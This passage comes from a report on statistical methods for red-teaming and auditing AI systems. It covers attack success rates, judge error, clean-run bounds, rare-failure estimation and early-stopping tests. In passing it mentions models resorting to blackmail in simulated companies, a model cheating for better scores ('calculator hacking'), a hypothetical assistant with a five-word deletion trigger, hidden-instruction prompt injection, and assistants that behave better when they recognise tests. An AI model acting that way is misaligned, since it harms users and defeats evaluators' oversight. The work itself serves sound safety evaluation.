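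Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the test must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

A common reason comparisons fail the first condition is that the methods get different numbers of attempts. In an earlier study they examined, a new attack method achieved 89% of its goals and an older one 31%, but the new method used the best of 392 responses for each goal, while the older one had a single response. A 1% chance of success per response becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 responses, so much of the advantage could have come from repetition. In their own experiment on a model from another study, repeating the original requests 50 times at a high temperature succeeded for 83% of goals. The best specialised method in that model's original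 study had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge.

Results also depend on whether the attacker can continue a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a comparison of 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products. Claude models failed on a low single-digit percentage of single messages and 11% to 16% of longer attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest failure rate of all, about 8%, in conversations. An attacker who can continue should do at least as well as one who must stop, if both start with the same messages. The two tests of Nova therefore probably differed in more than length, so it is unclear why the ranking changed.

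Errors by the judge can make equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from both. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of real successes against the first system and wrongly reports 16% of failed attacks as successes, while the corresponding figures for the second are 90% and 30%:

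- First system: 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%
- Second system: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60%

A tester who knows these error rates can correct the measured rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. For the second system, (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) gives 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately for each system and each attack method.

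Testers also need to check that the requests themselves break the rules. One study reported a success rate above 80% for political requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule, so a system that answered those two was behaving correctly.

The instructions given to testers can also change the result. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 versions and gave them to an automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. The findings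 about examples and definitions are weaker because these features came from the five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

A fair comparison also needs equal effort to attack each system. If a team spends two weeks developing attacks on one assistant and then tries them unchanged on a second, the second has an advantage. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round, so attacks developed on a weak model are a poor test of a strong one.

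Large differences can be informative despite some of these problems. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists success rates from a tracker run by Gray Swan, ranging from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, but doesn't give the number of attempts. If both models faced the same test, Argon is very probably the more robust. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate, 2.5%, is too close to Argon's for the difference to be interpreted without more detail.

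### Open-ended probing and standard suites

An auditor can let testers follow their curiosity or give every system the same fixed suite of adversarial cases. The argument for open-ended probing is that nobody can list every failure in advance. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such probing from much of their criticism when it aims to show that a failure exists, since one confirmed example is enough to show that, without measuring how often the failure occurs.

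Anthropic's own work shows why a fixed list of tests isn't enough. The company found that models in simulated companies sometimes resorted to blackmail, and it later reported substantial progress on those tests. It then used Petri to explore a wide range of other simulated jobs and found further worrying behaviour that repeating the blackmail tests alone would have missed.

Standard suites let testers compare results. If one team probes version 1 of an assistant and another probes version 2, fewer failures may mean that the assistant improved or that the second team was less skilled. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) criticises traditional red teaming for being episodic, and proposes turning its discoveries into repeatable tests for later versions. A suite also takes less work to rerun, and outsiders can check it more easily.

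Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standardised process in which auditors can choose their methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. They also want audit criteria protected against gaming. The Australian government's *Statement 28: Test for safety, robustness, and reliability* requires agencies to test with incorrect or harmful inputs, but only recommends adversarial testing.

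The two approaches can be used together, as when a researcher finds a behaviour with Petri and measures it with Bloom. But a discovery becomes less useful once it is a fixed test, because developers can repair that case without fixing the underlying fault. If D's owner learns which five words cause deletions and blocks that exact sequence, D will pass the test. A tester who starts from the same five words and changes one at a time may still find another sequence that causes deletions.

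## Rare behaviour and tests that find nothing

A file assistant that deletes nothing in 100 test runs may still delete files occasionally. If it deletes files in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing no deletions in 100 independent runs is 13%, because 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. If it deletes files in 10% of runs, only about one in 38,000 sets of 100 runs would show no deletions. A clean record therefore rules out high failure rates, and the tester has to calculate how high a rate must be to be ruled out.

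### The bound from a clean record

If the failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually set the 95% upper bound on *p* at the rate for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At any higher failure rate, *n* runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

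Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Clean independent runs | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% |

The bound is an upper limit, and the actual failure rate may be far lower. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3%, because that probability depends on which rates were plausible before the test. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, 100 clean runs give a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.9%. A tester with good reason to expect a low rate would get a lower figure.

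For 0 failures in 100 runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 3.6% rather than 3% because it is calculated with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures the lower end is always zero, so the tester can allow the whole 5% at the upper end, which gives the 3% bound. If any run fails, that bound no longer applies and the tester needs the intervals for small counts described earlier.

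### Ten cases with ten runs each

Suppose the tester's 100 runs are ten cases with ten runs each. The tester still has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87% chance of catching assistant A, which deletes files in 2% of runs of every case. Assistant B always deletes files on 2% of cases and never on the others, so repeating a case doesn't improve the chance of catching it, which is only 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%. The table also includes the assistant that deletes files in 20% of runs on a tenth of cases.

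| Design (100 runs) | A | In-between assistant | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case, 100 runs | 87% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 cases, 10 runs each | 87% | 61% | 18% |
| 100 cases, 1 run each | 87% | 87% | 87% |

An assistant that always fails on 20% of cases would pass all 100 runs of the ten-by-ten design 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A tester who treated those runs as independent would then report an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate.

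If the tester doesn't know which kind of assistant this is, it is safer to count cases than runs. For a given average failure rate, repeated runs are least likely to reveal failures in an assistant like B, so a bound that holds for B also holds for the others. Ten cases without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the average failure rate, however many times the tester ran each one. The same bound applies to ten templates with ten variants each if the assistant treats all variants of a template alike.

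### From 500 runs to a million uses

If 500 runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%, which still allows for up to 6,000 failures in a million uses. A failure rate of one in 100,000, as in the earlier example, would almost certainly go undetected in 500 runs but would produce about ten failures in a million uses.

Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. An assistant whose true rate is exactly one in 100,000 would probably fail this test, since it would average three failures in 300,000 runs. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 2.8 million, nearly 30 times lower than the bound.

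The expected number of failures is easy to mistake for the probability of at least one failure. If a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs per day is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and wrongly treats the two quantities as equal.

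Developers can sometimes run tests on this scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses, which is to take conversations from an earlier model's real traffic, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. One of the paper's registered predictions was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out such a rate for one behaviour takes about 100,000 conversations in which it never appears. An outside auditor with 500 runs has to get more information from each run, or choose the runs differently.

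### Forecasting from near misses

A run in which the assistant deletes no files may still have carried a real risk of deletion. The assistant may have a one-in-a-million chance of deleting files on one job and a one-in-50 chance on another. A single run of each will most likely involve no deletions, but the higher chance on the second job is a warning. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

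Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed query produces a given behaviour when the model samples its output. (A query is what earlier sections call a case.) From this they define two measures of risk for a deployment of *n* queries:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the elicitation probabilities.

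If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad output, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad output, is 63%.

The forecast of worst-query risk takes six steps:

1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set.
2. They convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). The score rises with *p* but has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000, and 0.37 for one half.
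3. They take the ten highest scores and work out, for each, the share *S* of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, *S* is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth.
4. They fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, through these ten points. The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare.
5. They extend the line to a deployment of *n* queries. The worst query in *n* has a share of about 1/*n*, so its score *Q* satisfies −log *n* = *aQ* + *b*. Rearranging gives *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
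6. They convert this score back into a probability, *p* = e^(−e^(−*Q*)).

The paper prints the formula in step 5 as −(log *n* − *b*)/*a*, with the sign of *b* reversed. The version above follows from the paper's own equation for the line and matches the formula in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026).

Suppose a tester has 1,000 jobs for a file assistant, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-riskiest job has a one-in-a-million chance of a deletion, and the riskiest has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line through their scores has *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −19.52. For 100,000 jobs, log *n* is 11.51, so *Q* = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) ≈ −1.41, and the forecast worst-query risk is 1.7%. With the sign before *b* as printed, the forecast would be 99.6%.

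In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of jobs multiplies −log *p* by two thirds, so the worst probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, then to about 10⁻²·⁷ and 10⁻¹·⁸. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which is straight on this plot.

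### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test set, and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the actual risk 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

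The average error of the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, because the others were off by at most one. Larger test sets reduced the error. For deployments of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

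Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, but useful instructions could take many other forms. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

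When estimates come from repeated sampling, the ten highest are partly due to luck. If a tester runs 1,000 jobs 100 times each on assistant A, the highest estimated deletion rate will be about 8%, although every job's true rate is 2%. Extending a line through the highest estimates would exaggerate the risk further.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the forecast: that the line stays straight up to the size of the deployment, and that the test set includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest. If the second assumption fails for Assistant B, the method has nothing to extrapolate from. Assistant B's elicitation probabilities are all 0 or 1, so a test set without a failure contains no near misses either.

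They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, from a public collection called WildChat. The behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had used the same instruction to produce all the queries for each substance, so their test sets probably missed fewer kinds of query than a sample of real conversations does. An auditor should therefore expect forecasts from real traffic to be less reliable and to underestimate the risk.

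Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its risks become easier to forecast. In a game where small models had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Only someone who can retrain the model can do this. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests and estimated the probability of any answer that another model judged harmful. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings gave reliable forecasts for the other 70%, which served as the deployment set. This was an easier test, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

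### Importance sampling

Testers can also use importance sampling, which makes rare failures common during the test and then corrects for this in the estimate. If a case *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and *q*(*x*) in the test, the tester weights each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The total weight of the failures divided by the number of runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use, provided that every case that can fail has some chance of appearing in the test.

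Suppose one job in 1,000 involves a folder with links to other locations. The assistant deletes the wrong files in 5% of these jobs and never in any others, so its true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.005%, or one in 20,000. A tester who draws 500 jobs at random has a 97.5% chance of seeing no wrong deletions.

Now suppose the tester suspects the links and draws half of the 500 jobs from folders that contain them. About 12 of those 250 jobs will lead to a deletion. Jobs from these folders are 500 times as common in the test as in use (0.5 against 0.001), so each deletion gets a weight of 0.002. The estimate is 12 × 0.002/500 = 0.0048%, with a standard error of about 0.0014 percentage points. Random sampling would need roughly 256,000 runs to be as precise.

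The small standard error can be misleading. The other 250 jobs were ordinary, and the fact that none of them failed only shows that the assistant fails on fewer than 1.2% of such jobs. If one of them had led to a deletion, its weight of about 2 would have raised the estimate from 0.005% to 0.4%. Importance sampling has measured the suspected fault fairly precisely, but the upper bound on the rate of all other faults is 1.2%, twice the 0.6% that 500 random jobs without a failure would have given.

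The weights also have to be right. If links occur in one job in 200 instead of the assumed one in 1,000, the estimate is a fifth of what it should be, and more runs won't correct it.

### What vehicle testing contributes

Engineers who simulate automated vehicles have used these methods for years, because crashes are rare and each simulation takes time. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), estimating a probability of 0.001 to within a relative error of 1% takes 10 million random simulations. The number of runs needed is about 1/(*pε²*), where *p* is the probability of failure and *ε* is the relative error, so a failure ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs.

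For vehicles, the importance sampler makes dangerous traffic more frequent, for example by having other cars brake hard more often. It is hard to choose how much more often. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes that an ideal choice would remove all random error from the estimate, but testers would already need to know the failure probability to make it. They therefore start with a guess and improve it as results come in.

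Research on self-driving cars also offers a useful way to define failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) measures how many seconds a car was from a collision and estimates how often this time falls below a threshold in normal traffic. It takes this approach because, it argues, nobody can prove a car's behaviour correct, since a car may have to break a traffic rule to avoid an out-of-control truck.

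A graded measure like this also makes multilevel splitting possible. The tester runs a batch of simulations and keeps the 10% that came closest to a collision. They then make slightly altered copies of those runs, keep only copies that come at least as close, and repeat with a stricter threshold. If 10% of the batch passes each of four thresholds, the probability of passing all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A few thousand simulations can be enough to estimate this, although the copies resemble one another and so provide less information than independent runs.

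*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) reports that splitting outperformed random sampling and importance sampling across several definitions of a traffic violation. For a file assistant, the levels might be listing a file as unnecessary, proposing its deletion, and deleting it. Splitting does not help with failures that have no intermediate stages.

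### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in language models by asking how often a model at temperature zero would produce a particular token when the input was a random string of a specified type, such as Python code or Spanish words. They ran three very small models on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

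Importance sampling worked best. It starts from random inputs and favours changes that make the target token more likely, much as an attacker would. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used for estimation if the tester can calculate the weights that correct for how it selects inputs. Properly weighted attacks can show how common a failure is in use, which an attack success rate alone does not show.

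Their second approach records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without searching for failing ones. It splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, so 1,000 real records yield a million artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token. The approach beat random sampling but not importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider it promising because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. If a model scrambles its input with a good cryptographic function, nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate.

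They studied only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent, a much simpler case than an agent that deletes files. Later work has extended the idea in several ways.

- **Rarer tokens.** Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, because it never finds an input that produces them. They apply multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity instead. Which method is best depends on the cost of errors. Wu and Hilton's second approach tends to overestimate rare events, and did better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily.
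- **Very reliable models.** *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to find school mathematics problems that models get wrong. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. The estimates had a relative standard error of about 1%, which would take at least 10 million random runs at such failure rates.
- **Random outputs.** Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and study the model's random choices. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered version, and weight each answer by how much less likely it is under the original. This matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.
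- **Outside access only.** Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. They use splitting to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts are strings of tokens that a formula derives from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities allow comparisons between models but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

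An auditor of a file assistant could rarely use any of these methods without changing them. The first requires access to the model's internals, the second concerns problems generated from templates, the third requires access to the model's weights, and the last measures failures on prompts that no user would write. But any tester who knows how common a suspected type of job is can oversample it, as in the example with links.

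### No failures seen, so rare enough?

Clients tend to read a clean record as evidence that they can go ahead. Written out in full, the inference needs several premises that usually go unstated:

1. The tester ran the assistant 300 times and noticed no deletions.
2. The runs were independent.
3. The cases and conditions were representative of real use.
4. The assistant and its use will stay the same.
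5. The tester would have noticed any deletion.
6. So, with 95% confidence, the assistant will delete files in fewer than 1% of jobs.
7. A rate of 1% is low enough for this client.
8. So the client can safely use the assistant.

Premise 2 fails if the 300 runs are repeats of a few cases. It can also fail if the runs all take place under the same conditions. In 2% of deployments, Assistant C always deletes files, so 300 different jobs in one set-up count as only one observation of a deployment. With *n* = 1, the upper bound on the share of deployments in which such an assistant fails is 95%.

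Premise 3 is hard to satisfy even with access to real traffic. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", a form of cheating to earn a better score, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The rate after release was 35.2. A tester with 10,000 of their simulated conversations would most likely have seen no cases and reported an upper bound of 30 per 100,000, which is below the real rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as the tools available, rather than to changes in what users asked. They also had to leave out conversations with attached files, the kind that matters most for a file assistant.

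Rewording can undermine premise 3 as well. Angell and colleagues found a harmful request that the model Phi-4 answered with a probability of about one in a million. The probability was 19% for the riskiest of 25 neutral rewordings. Finding no failures with one wording is therefore weak evidence about the others.

More runs before release can't help with premise 4, because the bound stops applying when the version or the pattern of use changes. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so the developer can see whether the worst queries are getting closer to producing a failure.

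If premise 5 fails and the tester notices only 60% of deletions, 300 clean runs rule out a noticed deletion rate above 1%, so the bound on the true rate is 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%. The tester can measure the detection rate by planting deletions in stored runs. If the tester catches all 20 of 20 planted deletions, the detection rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/20)), provided that the planted deletions are as hard to spot as real ones. The bound on the true rate is then about 1.2%, although combining two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence overall.

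False alarms matter too when the tester looks for very rare events. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. They found at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B for 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when they took only the model's most predictable answer. But a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved, so someone has to read the flagged answers before counting them.

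Premise 7 depends on the number of jobs and the harm done by each failure. A rate of 1% allows up to 10,000 deletions in a million jobs. If that is too many, the tester needs more runs or one of the methods for rare events. Those methods use assumptions in place of some of the extra runs.

| Premise | Repair | What the repair depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | One run per case, or a bound based on the number of cases or groups | Enough different cases |
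| Representative cases and conditions | Random samples from real use, with weights where the test oversamples something | Correct weights and a realistic environment |
| Stable system and use | A fixed version, a new sample after each change, monitoring after release | Noticing the change |
| Perfect detection | File comparisons, planted failures, a corrected bound | Planted failures that resemble real ones |
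| Low enough rate | More runs, importance sampling, splitting or forecasts from near misses | Knowing where to look, or risks that rise gradually |

None of these repairs helps if the assistant recognises tests and behaves better in them.

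## Planning the work and reporting the results

An imaginary accountancy firm has 50 offices, each with its own deployment of a file assistant. Staff ask it to summarise folders, rename documents and clear out old drafts. After losing some files in the spring, the partners hire a tester and pay for 1,000 runs to find out whether the assistant can keep working without supervision. Nobody yet knows which of the four assistants, A to D, the firm's assistant resembles.

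### Before the first run

According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation, advises testers with limited time and access to start with the decision that the result will inform. The partners will restrict the assistant if it deletes files without permission in 1% of jobs or more. They will accept a lower rate because they back up every night. This gives the tester a tolerable failure rate, which determines most of the plan.

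| Item | What the plan states |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant deletes files without permission in fewer than 1% of jobs |
| Population | All jobs that staff gave it in June, at all 50 offices, which are equally busy |
| Conditions | One dated model version, each office's own settings, sealed copies of the folders |
| Failure | At least one original file is gone after the run and nobody asked for its removal |
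| Crashed runs | They count as runs, and the tester compares the files as usual |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Decision rule | The result supports the claim if at most one of 500 random jobs leads to a deletion |

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) has evaluators declare a system's "operational envelope" before testing begins, along with acceptance criteria that they can check one at a time. The term comes from aerospace and refers here to the conditions under which the system supposedly performs acceptably.

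The decision rule comes from the binomial distribution. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of at most one deletion in 500 jobs is 4.0%, so the tester has less than a 5% risk of supporting a false claim. However, the rule often rejects assistants that satisfy the claim. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% will pass only 29% of the time, compared with 91% for one with a rate of 0.1%. If the partners want to avoid rejecting an assistant with a rate of 0.5%, they will need more runs.

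Writing the plan down first protects the result from judgements the tester makes after seeing it. Suppose the 500 jobs produce three deletions. The tester rechecks them and finds that one file was empty and another was a duplicate. Leaving both out reduces the count to one, and the assistant passes. Either exclusion might be sensible, but the tester looked for exclusions only because the count was too high. If the first count had been one, nobody would have searched the other 499 jobs for harm that the definition had missed.

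*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, therefore includes pre-registration, which means recording the plan before collecting the data. Evaluators may still depart from the plan, but they must document and justify the change. In the example, the tester would report three deletions and a failed test, then add that two of the files had no value.

### Dividing 1,000 runs

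The tester doesn't know what kind of fault to expect, so the plan has to give each kind some chance of appearing.

| Part of the work | Runs | Design |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 500 | Ten random June jobs from each office, once each |
| Changed conditions | 180 | The nine set-ups of the pairwise design, 20 jobs in each |
| Repetition | 120 | Three jobs that failed, 40 more runs of each |
| Search | 200 | Attempts to cause a deletion, and reruns of any that succeed |

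The partners can answer their question by running the 500 random jobs. Assistants A and B would each delete files in about ten of them, and C in exactly ten if its condition holds at one office in 50. Taking jobs from every office matters because C would do no harm at the other 49. An assistant like A has a 0.05% chance of passing the decision rule.

Repeated runs can wait until a job fails, because their main use here is to find out why it failed. The tester reruns each failed job 20 times in its original set-up, which separates A from B and C. The tester then changes the permissions, history, tools and time limit one at a time, with five runs for each change, to separate B from C. If fewer than three jobs fail, the tester uses the spare runs for the search.

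The 180 runs in changed conditions cover combinations that few or no offices use now but that an administrator could switch on at any time. If the failure rate in a set-up is 10%, twenty runs have an 88% chance of showing at least one deletion.

The search is the weakest part of the plan. Even with helpful feedback, finding the five words that trigger D could take up to 50,000 attempts. In 200 runs, the tester can try little more than some known tricks, such as hiding instructions in a document that the assistant will read. If the partners worried mainly about attackers, they should spend most of the money on the search and accept a vaguer answer about ordinary use.

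Using all 1,000 runs on random jobs would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.3% if none of them failed. The extra precision wouldn't change the partners' decision, because both figures are below their 1% limit. If the test failed, the partners wouldn't know what to repair.

### Why one test won't do

Financial auditors often test an automated control only once, so they might find 500 runs of one computer program excessive. A typical control blocks any payment without a matching purchase order. If it blocks one such payment correctly, it should block later ones too, because a program applies the same rule until somebody changes it. The auditor then checks that nobody could have changed the program or its data without approval. If the program treats different kinds of payment differently, the auditor tests each kind.

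This reasoning assumes consistent processing, which assistant A lacks. B handles each job consistently, but nobody can list its equivalent of "kinds of payment" in advance. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent AI oversight, accordingly rejects the idea that running a test once can verify such a system.

One test per case can still be enough for the ordinary software around the model. If the harness blocks every deletion until a person clicks "yes", the tester can check the block once for each way a file can disappear, including overwriting and moving. The tester needs repeated runs for behaviour that depends on the model's output.

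To test controls that depend on people, such as a clerk who has to sign each invoice, auditors choose a tolerable deviation rate, draw a random sample and count the deviations. If a sample of 59 has no deviations, they can say with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%, because a rate of 5% would produce such a sample only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). For a tolerable rate of 1%, they need a sample of 299 with no deviations.

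A fairly good clerk will probably fail a test that requires a clean sample of 59. A clerk who forgets 2% of signatures is well within the 5% limit but has only a 30% chance of passing. An auditor who expects some deviations can plan for them by taking a larger sample from the start.

| Deviations allowed | Sample for "below 5%" | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
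| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

### Stopping when the results look good

The table is easy to misuse. An auditor might draw 59 items, find one deviation and extend the sample to 93, then extend it to 124 after finding a second. Each sample size is correct by itself, but extending the sample this way gives the control three chances to pass.

If the true rate is exactly 5%, the control ought to fail, but it has a 4.9% chance of passing at 59, a 2.6% chance of failing at 59 and then passing at 93, and a 1.8% chance of passing only at 124. The total is 9.3%, nearly twice the stated risk, and checking at more points would raise it further. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who checks an ordinary p-value continuously is certain to reach a significant result eventually, even if there is no real effect.

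Stopping at a chosen precision can also bias estimates of rare failures, though less obviously. Ortin recommends running a case until its confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out, which avoids arbitrary numbers of runs. This works well for success rates in the middle of the range. When failures are rare, the interval is narrowest if none have occurred, so testing stops sooner. With a target width of 10 percentage points and Wilson intervals, a tester would stop after 35 runs without a deletion but continue to at least 51 after a single one. If the true deletion rate is 2% and the tester checks after every run from the 35th on, the estimates will average about 1.5%.

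### Tests that allow for early looks

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the tester checks the results. It works as if the tester started with one unit of play money and bet on each run, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly at the tolerable limit.

The firm's claim sets the limit at 1%, and the tester might bet that the true rate is 0.1%. Each clean run multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each deletion multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the tester can't expect to gain anything, and at higher rates they can expect to lose. A theorem called Ville's inequality shows that, in either case, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop and support the claim as soon as the money reaches 20, with an error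 risk of at most 5%. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

Being free to check the results at any point requires some extra runs. With no deletions, the money reaches 20 after 332 runs, compared with 299 for a sample size fixed in advance. With one deletion, it takes 587 runs, compared with 473.

If the firm's tester works through the offices in order, stopping early at 332 runs will leave 16 offices untested, with a 32% chance that one of them is the office where C fails. Stopping early is safe only if the tester picks each new job at random from the whole firm.

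Zhou, Vossler and colleagues allow the tester more freedom still, which makes their method suitable for searches. The tester may choose each new case in the light of all earlier results. Like any search, this can't measure an average failure rate, but it can test a pair of opposing hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. A failure mode is a group of cases that makes up at least a stated share of use and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold.
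- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor's way of searching will settle on such a group within a stated number of cases.

Suppose the threshold is 95% clean runs, and the tester suspects that the system does worse on jobs that involve linked folders. The tester bets that only 80% of those runs are clean. Each run with a deletion multiplies the tester's money by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. Three deletions in nine runs leave the tester with 22.8 times the starting amount, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that the system meets the threshold and shows that it has a weak spot. The tester could have switched to another type of job halfway through without invalidating the result.

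Evidence against the auditor's hypothesis means that the system passed this particular audit. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can reach this conclusion with useful reliability before the tester has run the agreed number of cases, since the auditor might still find a failure in those that remain. They also prove that passing implies general robustness only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

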